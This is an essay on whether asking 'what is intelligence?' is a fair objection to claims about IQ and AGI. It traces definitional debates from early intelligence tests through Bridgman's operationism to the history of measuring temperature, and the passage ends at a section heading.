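# Is "What Is Intelligence?" a Fair Objection? Definitions, Measurement and the Burden of Precision

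## What is the objection, and what is it aimed at?

In everyday speech, people call someone intelligent if they learn quickly, reason well and cope with unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tested for intelligence since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a set of puzzles for Paris schoolchildren. Most tests now report an intelligence quotient (IQ), which ranks a person relative to others. Computer scientists borrowed the word for artificial intelligence, and some companies say that they are building, or have already built, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Neither field has agreed on a definition, so anyone who doubts a claim about IQ or AGI can reply, "But what is intelligence?" Sometimes this is a request for information, but it is an objection when the speaker means that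 the claim means nothing until somebody answers.

In *But how do you define "intelligence"?* (2018), Nick Robinson reported that he heard this question more than any other when he talked about AI, always in a dismissive tone, and that some of the people asking were AI researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quoted three such researchers in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). All three had been asked when human-level AI would arrive. Pat Hayes, a past president of the main scholarly society for AI, did not think the question was answerable, because he did not accept the notion of human-level intelligence "as meaningful". William Uther replied, "I do not think this term is well defined." Alan Bundy doubted that the concept was "well formed". Uther's answer is the mildest, since a badly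 defined term may only need a better definition, whereas Hayes rejected the notion itself.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski raised the objection against an argument instead of a forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly pass human intelligence and become very dangerous. One of Cegłowski's replies, in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is titled "The Argument From Wooly Definitions". He listed five things that "general intelligence" can mean, depending on context: humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to model human behaviour, proficiency with language, and the capacity to predict the future correctly. He also objected that if people can define intelligence only by pointing to themselves, they do not know whether it is a quantity that anything can maximise.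 He suggested that the human level might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter mind might be useless for some other reason, such as crippling despair.

Keith Adams, an engineer who was at Facebook's AI laboratory when it started, makes a more technical objection of the same kind in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the site of the venture firm Pebblebed. Adams (2026) argues that no concept in mathematics, information theory or computer science corresponds to "intelligence" in a way that would let anyone prove theorems about it, compute its limits or test a system for its presence, and that abbreviations such as AGI only make the word sound technical. He contrasts intelligence with computational hardness. Roughly, a problem is hard if theorists have strong grounds to think no computer can solve it efficiently, whatever program it runs. Adams asks for this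 precision because some of those who fear advanced AI want to nationalise the industry or ban whole lines of research, and he thinks such extreme measures need a formal theory behind them.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Two Australian academics disputed him in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, a factual challenge that assumes the term is clear enough to argue with. Rebecca Johnson objected to the term itself, holding that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge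 the model by. OpenAI has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, had gone further and linked the vagueness to motive, writing that definitions of AGI mostly vary to suit the economic arrangements of those who say they are creating it.

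The objection is much older than AI. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the intelligence tests that the United States Army had given to about 1.7 million men during the First World War. The writer Lothrop Stoddard had concluded from the results that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen. *Debunking Intelligence Experts* (Lippmann, 1922) explained that Binet had set mental ages by trying out puzzles on children. A puzzle that about 65 percent of seven-year-olds could pass became a test for the mental age of seven. Lewis Terman of Stanford University rebuilt the scale on Californian children and set its adult level largely from some 400 adults. The army's far larger sample scored below those 400, and Stoddard's conclusion therefore amounted to saying that the average adult falls short of the average adult. Lippmann called this not incorrect but "nonsense", like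 saying that the average mile is three quarters of a mile long. He also objected more broadly that intelligence was a complicated notion that nobody had yet succeeded in defining, so nobody knew whether the puzzles tested it.

### Which kind of definition?

A person who asks for a definition may want any of several kinds, and *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* (Swartz, 1997) lists seven. The most familiar is the dictionary definition, which gives readers enough information to understand a word and use it. Intelligence has plenty of these, and people who press the objection seldom lack one. Lippmann offered one in the middle of his attack, writing that everyone has a rough idea that the word means being able to cope successfully with the problems people face. His difficulty was in saying which problems, and what counts as success.

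A stipulative definition assigns a word a meaning without any commitment to earlier usage, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains, so a lack of fit with that usage cannot refute it. Muehlhauser proposed such a definition, using "intelligence" for an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains, divided by the resources it uses, and he admitted that this was still imprecise. Results based on a stipulative definition hold only for the word as redefined. If a psychologist stipulates that "intelligence" means speed at mental arithmetic, her findings about arithmetic stand, but they don't yet show anything about what everyone else meant by the word.

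An operational definition of a term specifies a procedure and the result that makes the term apply. Hitchcock (2020) gives the example of the labour-force survey question used to decide whether a person without a job is labelled "unemployed". The famous example for mental tests comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that measurable intelligence must at the start mean the capacity to do well in an intelligence test, or in short, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He offered this as a narrow starting point for later observation to widen. Some philosophers and scientists have held the stronger view, called operationism, that a concept never means more than the operations used to measure it.

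An operational definition can be exact and still fail to capture what it is meant to define. According to documents reported in the press, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The writer Mike Brock criticizes this definition in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), a newsletter essay criticizing both IQ scores and claims about AI. An accountant could apply the test, but Brock objects that a firm could earn the sum from a product nobody would call a mind.

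The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. The new concept keeps the central uses of the old one and departs from the rest where that is useful, so explication lies between reporting a usage and inventing one. Carnap's example was "fish". Everyday speech once applied the word to whales, but zoologists defined a narrower class, and far more general truths hold for that class than for everything that swims. Carnap called this merit fruitfulness. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies his criteria to intelligence and quotes his remark that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, then dropped it when they failed to find the laws they expected to connect it with anything else. By this standard, a definition is justified by what people discover with it, which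 they can rarely judge in advance.

### Four charges in one question

"But what is intelligence?" can express at least four different objections, and Hayes, Cegłowski, Lippmann and Brock were not all making the same one. Each objection depends on different facts.

One charge is that the claim is meaningless, so no evidence could bear on it. This charge succeeds only if no reading of "intelligent" makes the claim true or false, or none that the speaker will accept. An example would be "The galaxy is growing more intelligent", said by someone who can name no observation that would count for or against it. Hayes's answer is of this type. *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh* (2008) applies the charge to research on g, the general factor, which is a statistical summary of the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. The paper dismisses one statement about general intelligence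 as meaningless while intelligence remains "empirically undefined". It accepts that Charles Spearman, the psychologist who introduced g, also made the testable claim that a single trait underlies all the tests, so that the remaining correlations between tests fall to zero once that trait is held constant. The paper calls this claim false. A false claim has a meaning, so this criticism should not be confused with the charge of meaninglessness.

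Vagueness is a lesser fault than meaninglessness. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002). Muehlhauser's example was "self-driving car", a phrase engineers and journalists have used since the 1930s. It clearly excludes a bicycle, but it is unclear whether it covers a car that follows a buried cable, or one that drove itself for 98.2 percent of a trip across the United States in 1995. To show that a vague term is meaningless in a particular dispute, an objector has to show that the disputed case is borderline and that nothing can settle it. Some disputes about AGI do seem to be like that. In 2023 a group of researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that people largely agreed about what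 the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

Lippmann's "nonsense" is a different charge again, though it sounds the same. He could show that Stoddard's sentence was nonsense only because "mental age" had a fairly exact definition, which Stoddard had ignored.

The question can also be a charge of equivocation, which means using one word in two senses within an argument so that the conclusion does not follow. Equivocation differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because its one meaning has no exact boundary, whereas "bank" has two meanings, and defining each more precisely would not stop a speaker from switching between them. The charge succeeds when no single sense of the word makes all the premises true. It is not enough that other people use the word in many senses. An argument that does equivocate is "Intelligence stops growing at fourteen, so a surgeon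 of fifty has no better a mind than a schoolboy." Boring traced this confusion to the vocabulary of his own profession. The capacity that the tests measured did seem to stop improving at about fourteen on average, but by calling it "mental age", psychologists had equated it with the whole mind. Skill and knowledge presumably go on accumulating throughout adult life, and Boring noted that the army had competent surgeons who scored low.

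Cegłowski's five senses of "general intelligence" could support a charge of this kind, but he would have to point to the step in Bostrom's argument where one sense replaces another. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), describes a shift in meaning that a critic could look for. "General" used to describe the breadth of what a system can do, but many people now hear "AGI" as a claim about its level of ability, often a superhuman one. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, whereas the first large language models were, in the view of the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas, general but barely articulate. Because breadth and level vary separately, an argument that a system is general does not establish that it is superhuman.

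A third complaint is that the scores are real but do not measure what people say they measure. Psychologists use the word "construct" for an attribute, such as intelligence or depression, that they cannot observe directly and instead infer from indicators, such as answers to test items or reports of low mood. Researchers now use constructs to study machines too. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) cites an analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks in which three constructs (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for much of the difference in scores.

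People often confuse two properties of a score, reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency. Boring reported that people who repeat an intelligence test cannot change their scores much, however hard they try, and that a second test spreads the same people out in about the same way. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the thing named. A tape measure around the skull gives nearly the same figure every time, but that figure doesn't indicate how well the person reasons. The measurement charge can therefore succeed against a highly reliable test, but it needs evidence that something else drives the scores or that they don't correlate with what the construct should correlate with. For example, an English vocabulary test given to recent immigrants may rank them by their years in the country. How fully one must define a construct before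 judging its validity is disputed.

Lippmann's broader complaint was that the puzzles might or might not test intelligence, and that the only check was to see whether the results agreed with other tests of intelligence. That invites a charge of circularity, which *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces through a century of writing about the tests. The complaint also presupposes that "intelligence" means something, so a critic cannot consistently claim both that the word is meaningless and that the tests fail to measure what it refers to.

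Johnson's remarks on Astra have the same form. Brockman had pointed to the model's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares machines with people on unfamiliar problems. Johnson answered that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show a new category of intelligence. The foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues more generally that researchers often treat a benchmark score as a proxy for intelligence without justifying that assumption. Brock objects to the scale. An IQ score shows how a person did relative to other people, and someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. He says he can make this complaint without any definition of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject a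 single linear scale, because they think AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others.

The last charge is that the word "intelligence" names an effect without explaining it. "She solves hard problems because she is intelligent" explains nothing if "intelligent" only means that she solves hard problems. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a play where a candidate doctor says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The charge succeeds only if "intelligence" refers to nothing beyond the performances it is supposed to explain, and so not to a common cause that someone could identify in another way.

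The objection to IQ tests is usually aimed at g. Factor analysis, the statistical method that extracts g from test scores, can show that one common cause would account for the correlations between them. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that many other causal arrangements would produce the same correlations, and that one could use g as shorthand for performance on a group of tests without treating it as a cause. In *Can IQ change?* (1998), the psychologist Michael Howe doubted that the capabilities that determine how well a person does on an intelligence test are unique or especially fundamental. These objections don't make the scores wrong, since a shorthand can be accurate and even predictive without explaining anything.

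The objection, when aimed at AI, concerns what a machine's intelligence would bring about. Bostrom has said that intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to people. His example is the gorilla, whose fate depends on what humans do. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) asks which properties of the humans and animals in the comparison carry over to software. If the answer is only that the software will be "much smarter", he writes, the argument again relies on a word it left undefined. He wants to know what the machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

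## Is a concept nothing more than the way it is measured?

Operationism is the doctrine that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Both sides in a dispute about intelligence can use it. A psychologist can answer "what is intelligence?" by pointing to a test, and a critic can reply that talk of an intelligence beyond the test, or in a machine that nobody knows how to test, is meaningless. Percy Williams Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, developed the doctrine after his pressure gauges broke.

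Bridgman studied matter under high pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and all the existing gauges broke down at those pressures. He could not say how high the pressure was until he found a new way to measure it, and he had to find others as he broke his own records. As he put it much later, "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff," so he could not have told from the word "pressure" where the gauges would stop working.

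He took his other lesson from Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, which he first studied closely when he had to teach it in 1914. Isaac Newton had declined to define time because he thought everyone knew what it was, and physicists after him assumed that any two events either happen at the same moment or do not. Einstein (1920), in *Relativity*, asked readers to suppose that lightning struck a railway line at two distant places, A and B, at the same moment. The claim sounds clear, but checking it requires a method. Einstein's imagined reader suggests placing an observer halfway between A and B, with mirrors that show both places at once. If the observer sees the two flashes together, the strikes were simultaneous.

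Einstein objects that the method works only if light takes as long to come from A as from B. Nobody can time the two journeys without clocks at A and B that already agree, which is what the method was supposed to provide. The reader answers that the equal times are a stipulation that lets us apply "simultaneous" to distant events, not a claim about light, and that the stipulation only has to determine whether the events are simultaneous in every actual case.

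Einstein accepted this answer and applied the same method to a moving train. An observer on the embankment judges that a passenger is level with the midpoint when the lightning strikes, but she is travelling towards B, so the light from B reaches her before the light from A. With the train as the frame of reference, B was therefore struck first. Neither the passenger nor the observer is mistaken. Physicists had tacitly assumed that a statement of time holds for everyone, regardless of their motion. This assumption made the constant speed of light in a vacuum seem incompatible with the principle that the laws of nature are the same for all observers in steady motion. Once Einstein dropped it, the conflict disappeared.

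It is hard to think of a more fruitful demand for a definition than Einstein's, which concerned the simultaneity of distant events. People could already tell whether two things happened together in one place, and his method relies on that ability without defining it, since the observer has to see the flashes arrive together. But nobody had said how to judge whether distant events were simultaneous, and physics was in trouble there. Einstein also proposed a way to judge it. Someone who asks "but what is intelligence?" could likewise name a case where the usual ways of judging intelligence fail and suggest how one might judge it.

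Bridgman regretted that physics had needed Einstein at all. He thought a shrewd enough analysis of how people judge simultaneity would have prepared physicists for at least the possibility that it depends on the observer. He was careful to say "possibility". No definition could have shown that the passenger and the observer on the embankment disagree, because whether they do depends on how light behaves.

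### One word, several lengths

Bridgman (1927), in *The logic of modern physics*, turned this lesson into a general rule that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. To measure a house lot, a person lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and repeats, counting the rod lengths. A careful person also checks that the rod is at its standard temperature and is not a magnet. Bridgman held that this procedure is all that length means for ordinary objects.

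Nobody can measure the distance to the Moon with rods. Scientists can work it out from the time light takes to go there and back, which relies on the speed of light instead of the stiffness of a rod. This method is impractical for the stars, because the light would take years to return, if any were reflected at all. Astronomers infer the distance of the nearer stars from parallax, the small shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth moves. For more distant stars, they extend a connection between brightness and spectrum found among the nearer ones. Rod, light signal and astronomical inference are three operations, so by Bridgman's rule they give three concepts, and strictly each should have its own name. He allowed one name for convenience, provided that the new operation gives the same numbers as the old one, within experimental error, wherever people can carry out both. He warned that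 this convenience might turn out to have been "purchased at too high a price".

He gave an example of two ways of measuring length that do give different results. To measure a moving streetcar, someone can climb aboard with a metre stick. In Einstein's method, observers with synchronized clocks stand along the road, and the two who are level with the ends of the car at the same instant measure the distance between themselves. As far as anyone could tell, the first length doesn't depend on the car's speed, but the second does. The difference is too small to notice at the speed of a streetcar, so a physicist who used one word for both lengths would get into trouble only with very fast objects.

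The rule is most persuasive at very small scales. Physicists of the 1920s gave the diameter of an electron as about a ten-trillionth of a centimetre. They calculated this from the equations of electrical theory, assuming that the equations still hold at that scale. To check that assumption, they would have had to measure distances inside the electron, but the only distances available there came from the same equations. Bridgman concluded that length was no longer a separate concept at this scale.

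Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had used length to make the opposite point about mental tests. He argued that an intelligence test is unlike a foot rule because people have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules. Bridgman's analysis weakens this contrast, because a foot rule can't measure a molecule, and the claim that the soldier and the molecule have the same property in different amounts depends on a good deal of theory. But physicists could check much of that theory, and Lippmann could fairly ask what checks the testers had.

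Bridgman concluded from his rule that a question has meaning only if some operation could answer it. The mathematician William Clifford had asked whether everything might be changing size together as the solar system moves through space. Any measuring rod would change too, so no measurement could settle the matter, and Bridgman judged the question meaningless. He suspected the same of many questions about society and philosophy, though he conceded that a serious questioner always has some intention in asking. He also predicted that operational thinking would at first be an "unsocial virtue", and that those who practised it would become unpopular by demanding the meaning of the simplest terms in every argument.

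### From physics to psychology

In 1923, four years before Bridgman's book, Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Historians have disagreed about how close his position was to Bridgman's. Sander Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* calls Boring a proto-operationist who equated intelligence with the operations that measure it. Green's *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (1992), a history of operationism in psychology, sees significant differences between the two men. Boring's own text supports Green's reading, because it offers the definition only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition" and begins extending it in the next paragraph.

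Boring took the imperfect correlations between mental tests as a sign that each test draws partly on a common factor and partly on some special ability. He compared the common factor to power in physics, the work done in a given time, and a special ability to a machine that uses the power. By the end of the article he described intelligence as a common factor in many abilities and said that it develops mostly in childhood. None of this would make sense if "intelligence" meant only a score. He also refused to count a rat's success in a maze as a sign of intelligence until someone had shown that it correlates with the other measures. So he did not think that a procedure measures intelligence merely because somebody calls it an intelligence test.

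Bridgman's book gave psychologists a more aggressive version. One of the first to use it was H. M. Johnson, a psychologist in Pittsburgh, in 1930. His target was Fechner's law, which relates the size of a stimulus, such as the brightness of a lamp, to the sensation it causes:

γ = k · log(β / b)

Here β is the size of the stimulus, b is the threshold (roughly the weakest stimulus a person can detect), and k is a constant. Psychologists read γ as the intensity of the sensation. Johnson objected that they got γ only by calculating it from the other quantities, so γ meant that calculation and nothing else. Anyone who said that γ was how bright the lamp felt would need to measure the feeling separately and show that the two agreed.

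Stanley Smith Stevens, a student of Boring's at Harvard, turned such arguments into a programme in 1935. He called for a revolution in psychology that would put an end to revolutions, by tying every concept to public, repeatable operations. He thought that all operations reduce to discriminations, which are judgments of whether two things differ. Even reading a length off a scale requires seeing that the end of the object lines up with a mark. Stevens advised scientists who cannot agree on a term to move to simpler ones until they do. If two observers dispute whether a man is angry, they can ask whether he is violent, and if they dispute that, whether his movements are sudden. They usually agree well before they reach the simplest discriminations. This is a sensible way to handle a request for definitions, because it stops when the people disputing the term understand each other.

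The psychologist Sigmund Koch later recalled that within a few years virtually everyone in the field was some kind of operationist. Koch (1993) complained that his colleagues knew little more of Bridgman than one slogan, taken out of context. The sentence after the slogan matters because it allows for mental operations as well as physical ones. Using letters and drafts from the Harvard archives, Verhaegh found that the psychologists there mostly used operationism to justify what they were already doing and to attack rival schools. In 1930 Boring scolded B. F. Skinner, then a graduate student, for giving the word "reflex" an "almost bizarre" new meaning, though Skinner's definition was operational. Four years later Boring was helping Stevens write his manifesto, and the line about ending revolutions was Boring's. Bridgman privately called Stevens's version of operationism "just plain twisted".

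Edward Tolman, who worked with rats at the University of California, used operational definitions more practically. He needed to control how hungry his animals were, so he defined hunger by the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. To see how hunger showed in behaviour, he also counted how often a rat would cross an electrified grid to reach food after different periods without it. He hoped that plotting these crossings against hours without food would let him infer a rat's demand for food in other experiments where its behaviour did not reveal it directly.

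### If the test defines the concept, can a test be wrong?

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that extreme operationism rules out asking whether a method of measurement is valid. If "hunger" means the number of grid crossings, then counting grid crossings measures hunger by definition, and no result could show otherwise.

Tolman's own figures show the problem with this. The number of crossings rose until the rats had gone 48 hours without food, stayed about level until 96 hours, and then fell. If the grid test defines hunger, a rat grows no hungrier after two days and becomes less hungry after four. Green calls this nonsense. The rat has reached the limit of its running by the second day, and by the fourth it is weak from starvation. Almost anyone would agree, but a strict operationist cannot, because that would mean judging the test against a hunger that exists apart from it.

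In 1945 *Psychological Review* held a symposium on operationism and asked the contributors how anyone can talk of improving a test if there is no criterion outside it. Boring answered that psychologists improve a test by establishing its equivalence to something else. Bridgman called the first definition only the start of a process of "spiral approximation". The philosopher Herbert Feigl thought it began a "long labor of adjustment and redefinition". These are good answers, but they all depend on the first test being open to correction. Under strict operationism, a concept is nothing more than the way it is measured, so there is nothing to correct the test against.

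Gillies's objection therefore defeats operationism as a theory of meaning and leaves Boring's provisional formula standing.

### How many concepts of length are there?

If every operation defines its own concept, each new way of measuring adds another concept. L. J. Russell noticed in 1928 that this would have odd results. Suppose a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation give the same figure for the width of a field. Normally the agreement would give us more confidence in both measurements. But if they measure two different things, the match means no more than if a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across the person's chest both read 37. There is also no obvious point at which to stop dividing concepts, because two rulers, or one ruler used by two people, also involve different operations.

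The philosopher Carl Hempel's main criticism of this view, in 1966, was that a separate concept for each measuring procedure would be "practically unmanageable, but theoretically endless". It would also defeat one of the main aims of science, a simple and unified account of what people observe. Scientists discover laws connecting concepts, and they often change how they originally measured something because those laws have shown a better way. They could not do so if the concept were defined by the first procedure used to measure it.

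Boring had reported that two different intelligence tests put the same people in nearly the same order. On the strict doctrine, the tests define two intelligences, and their agreement is no more remarkable than Russell's two readings of 37. Psychologists think the agreement needs explaining. Both tests may measure a single ability, or the agreement may come from practice with the kind of puzzle that both use.

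Bridgman replied that his critics assumed there is one concept of length and then asked how various methods could measure it. He thought people had to discover that two methods measure the same thing, and that until they did, it was safer to treat them as separate. His streetcar example shows why this caution is needed, and people faced the same uncertainty when they measured temperatures too high for a mercury thermometer. But the caution is advice about evidence, and a person can follow it without believing that the meaning of "length" changes with the instrument. It is easier to follow without that belief. *Operationism again*, a reply to a defence of the doctrine, argues that several measurements of one concept make sense only if the concept is somehow separate from the operations that measure it.

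### What counts as an operation?

Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, argued that Bridgman's rule is either too strict or trivial, depending on what counts as an operation. If only laboratory procedures count, the rule excludes the stress inside a solid beam, where physicists cannot put an instrument, and the wavefunction of quantum mechanics, which has no instrument of its own. Bridgman accepted both concepts because he also allowed "paper-and-pencil" operations, such as calculation, and mental ones, such as counting. But if those are allowed, the rule does not exclude absolute time, as it was supposed to, because a follower of Newton can calculate with absolute time as easily as with any other quantity.

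Bridgman avoided the difficulty by allowing theorists to invent concepts freely, provided that the theory connected to instruments somewhere. The physicist R. B. Lindsay observed that this was Einstein's position. Bridgman had criticised Einstein for abandoning the lesson of special relativity in the general theory, and doubted that the curvature of space-time was close enough to physical experience to serve as an ultimate explanation. Einstein answered that a physical theory does not need a separate operational test for each of its assertions. General relativity became the standard theory of gravity, which is strong evidence against requiring every concept in a theory to have its own measuring procedure.

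Margenau's question was awkward for the psychologists too. They had hoped to get rid of introspection, in which people report on their own experience. But their experiments depended on spoken instructions and answers, and if those were acceptable operations, it was hard to say why a person's report of a pain was not. In *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, an essay published in extracts by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner wrote that Bridgman's statement about concepts being synonymous with operations "cannot be taken literally", and that nobody had an equally explicit replacement. He gave the example of "I am hungry", which may mean that the speaker has not eaten for a long time, that the food makes the speaker's mouth water, or that the speaker has hunger pangs. Each can pass for a synonym of "I am hungry", but they are not synonyms of one another.

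### Bridgman's retreat, and what survives

Bridgman gave up the slogan within about ten years. In 1938 he said that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now thought that one had to know the conditions under which he would use a term to know what he meant by it, and measuring is only one of the things people do with a word. By a 1953 symposium, he felt that he had "created a Frankenstein". He disliked the word "operationalism" because it suggested a dogma, and he admitted that he had never worked out what makes an operation suitable. He had written his 1927 book in the hope that physicists could analyse their thinking so thoroughly that they would never be unprepared for a new idea. In 1959 he found it incomprehensible that he had thought himself capable of this.

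He kept the habit of asking what people do when they apply a word. The habit helps anyone decide whether two claims about intelligence are about the same thing, and it does not require them to believe that a claim without a procedure is meaningless.

The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks that many psychologists never equated a concept with the way it is measured. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, scientists who offered operational definitions were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts". They were stating which observations they would, for now, treat as signs of what they wanted to study. Feest (2025), in *Operationism in Psychology*, develops this into an account of how research begins on something nobody yet understands. She argues that the psychologists' debate was really about how to run investigations rather than about theories of meaning,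 and treats operational definitions as tools for that work.

In *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, an interview with Sutton (2025), she used implicit memory to explain the idea. In a priming test, an earlier encounter with something, such as a word, affects how a person responds later, whether or not the person remembers it. Researchers found that under some conditions people did badly on ordinary tests of recall and recognition but well on priming tests. They inferred that there was a distinct kind of memory, but at first they could say little about it except that priming tests reveal it. Requiring a full definition at that stage would have meant asking for findings they did not yet have. The provisional definition let them design experiments, which can lead to other ways of measuring the same thing and to a better concept.

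Green is more critical, arguing that Tolman reversed operationism. Bridgman wanted to replace obscure concepts with operations, but Tolman kept the concepts and treated the operations as symptoms of them. Green calls this indirect measurement rather than operational definition, and says it brings back the problem Bridgman had set out to remove, which is how to make sense of something nobody can observe. He is right that "operational definition" no longer fits. The philosopher Mario Bunge proposed "indicator hypothesis" instead, which has the advantage that a hypothesis can be false. But Green's problem is fatal only if scientists have to solve it before they start work, and the memory researchers did not have to.

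Some psychologists have since moved further from Bridgman. Many current methods infer a construct by fitting a model to the data. *Re-assessing the role of operational definitions in psychology* argues that these methods give up the fixed procedures and repeatability that operational definitions were meant to ensure, and that they measure better as a result.

From the 1950s psychologists also had a better way to correct a provisional definition. They looked for several procedures with different weaknesses, which they called converging operations, rather than relying on one. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's work on construct validity shares this approach. Tolman's starving rats show how it could work. Hours without food and grid crossings agree for two days and then diverge, and nobody can tell from those two measures alone whether hunger has stopped growing or the rats have become too weak to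 run. A third measure that requires no running, such as how much a rat salivates at the smell of food, could help to decide. If the rat still salivates heavily on the fifth day, the grid test has probably stopped tracking hunger.

Extra measures also make it possible to test statements that used to be true by definition. If "hunger" means only hours without food, a rat must be hungrier after 40 hours than after 20. Once there is a separate way to measure hunger, that statement could turn out to be false.

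## Can something be measured before it is defined?

Tolman could not observe hunger directly, so he could check each measure of it only against other measures. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature, but they solved it so thoroughly that few people remember it. Defenders of intelligence research often cite their success to show that measurement can come before definition. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. A set of NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduces many of the original readings.

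### From warm hands to fixed points

People first judged heat by touch, which detects large differences but is inconsistent. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

Around 1600, experimenters in Italy began to use thermoscopes. A simple thermoscope is a glass bulb of air with a long neck standing in a dish of liquid. When the air warms, it expands and pushes the liquid down the neck. The glass has no numbers, so a thermoscope shows only which of two things is hotter. People had reason to trust it because it mostly agreed with what their hands felt, and once they trusted it, they could rely on it when the two disagreed. In the lukewarm bowl, the liquid settles at one height, which suggests that the bowl has one temperature and that the hands are misleading.

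The liquid in the thermoscope also moved when atmospheric pressure changed, because the dish was open to the air. Experimenters came to understand this after the invention of the barometer in the 1640s, and they turned to sealed tubes.

Comparing readings from different places also required fixed points, which are events or places that always have the same temperature. NYU lists proposals including freezing water, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and, as late as 1771, the point at which wax sets. A candidate can be tested with a thermoscope, without using numbers. If the liquid reaches the same mark every time someone puts the instrument in boiling water, then boiling water is a fixed point.

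The boiling point of water turned out to be less fixed than people had hoped. In 1776 the Royal Society of London set up a committee, which recommended a standard atmospheric pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury, since water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls. It also advised covering the whole thermometer with boiling water or steam, because the mercury in an exposed stem may be cooler than the mercury in the bulb. Even then, water that has lost its dissolved air can grow much hotter than usual before it boils. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) concludes that fixed points came from "disciplined handling of a materially messy world".

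### The circle

An instrument maker with two fixed points can mark them as 0 and 100 on a tube of mercury and divide the space between them into a hundred equal lengths. These lengths correspond to equal steps of temperature only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning that it concerns a law. An experimenter wants to know the temperature, X, but can observe only the height of the mercury, Y, and infers X from Y by a law, X = f(Y). To test the law, the experimenter would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but can get values of X only by using the law. So to check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, the experimenter must already be able to measure temperature.

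Using a different liquid does not help. These are the readings of three thermometers, all marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, when someone puts them in the same places:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water is an especially poor choice because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees, so a water thermometer does not rank temperatures correctly near freezing. But the table does not show that mercury is right and alcohol wrong. The disagreement is a problem for anyone who thinks the bath has one real temperature. A strict operationist could instead accept three kinds of temperature, and someone who thinks scales are conventions could choose one.

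In 1772, Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, published an attempt to settle the matter. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed in an insulated vessel, should reach a temperature exactly halfway between the two. On De Luc's scale, which had 80 degrees between the fixed points, this was 40. At that temperature his mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc wrote, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral" for making thermometers.

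In his calculation, he assumed that a given amount of water needs the same quantity of heat for each degree it warms. To check this, he would have needed a thermometer with equal degrees.

### Heat is not temperature

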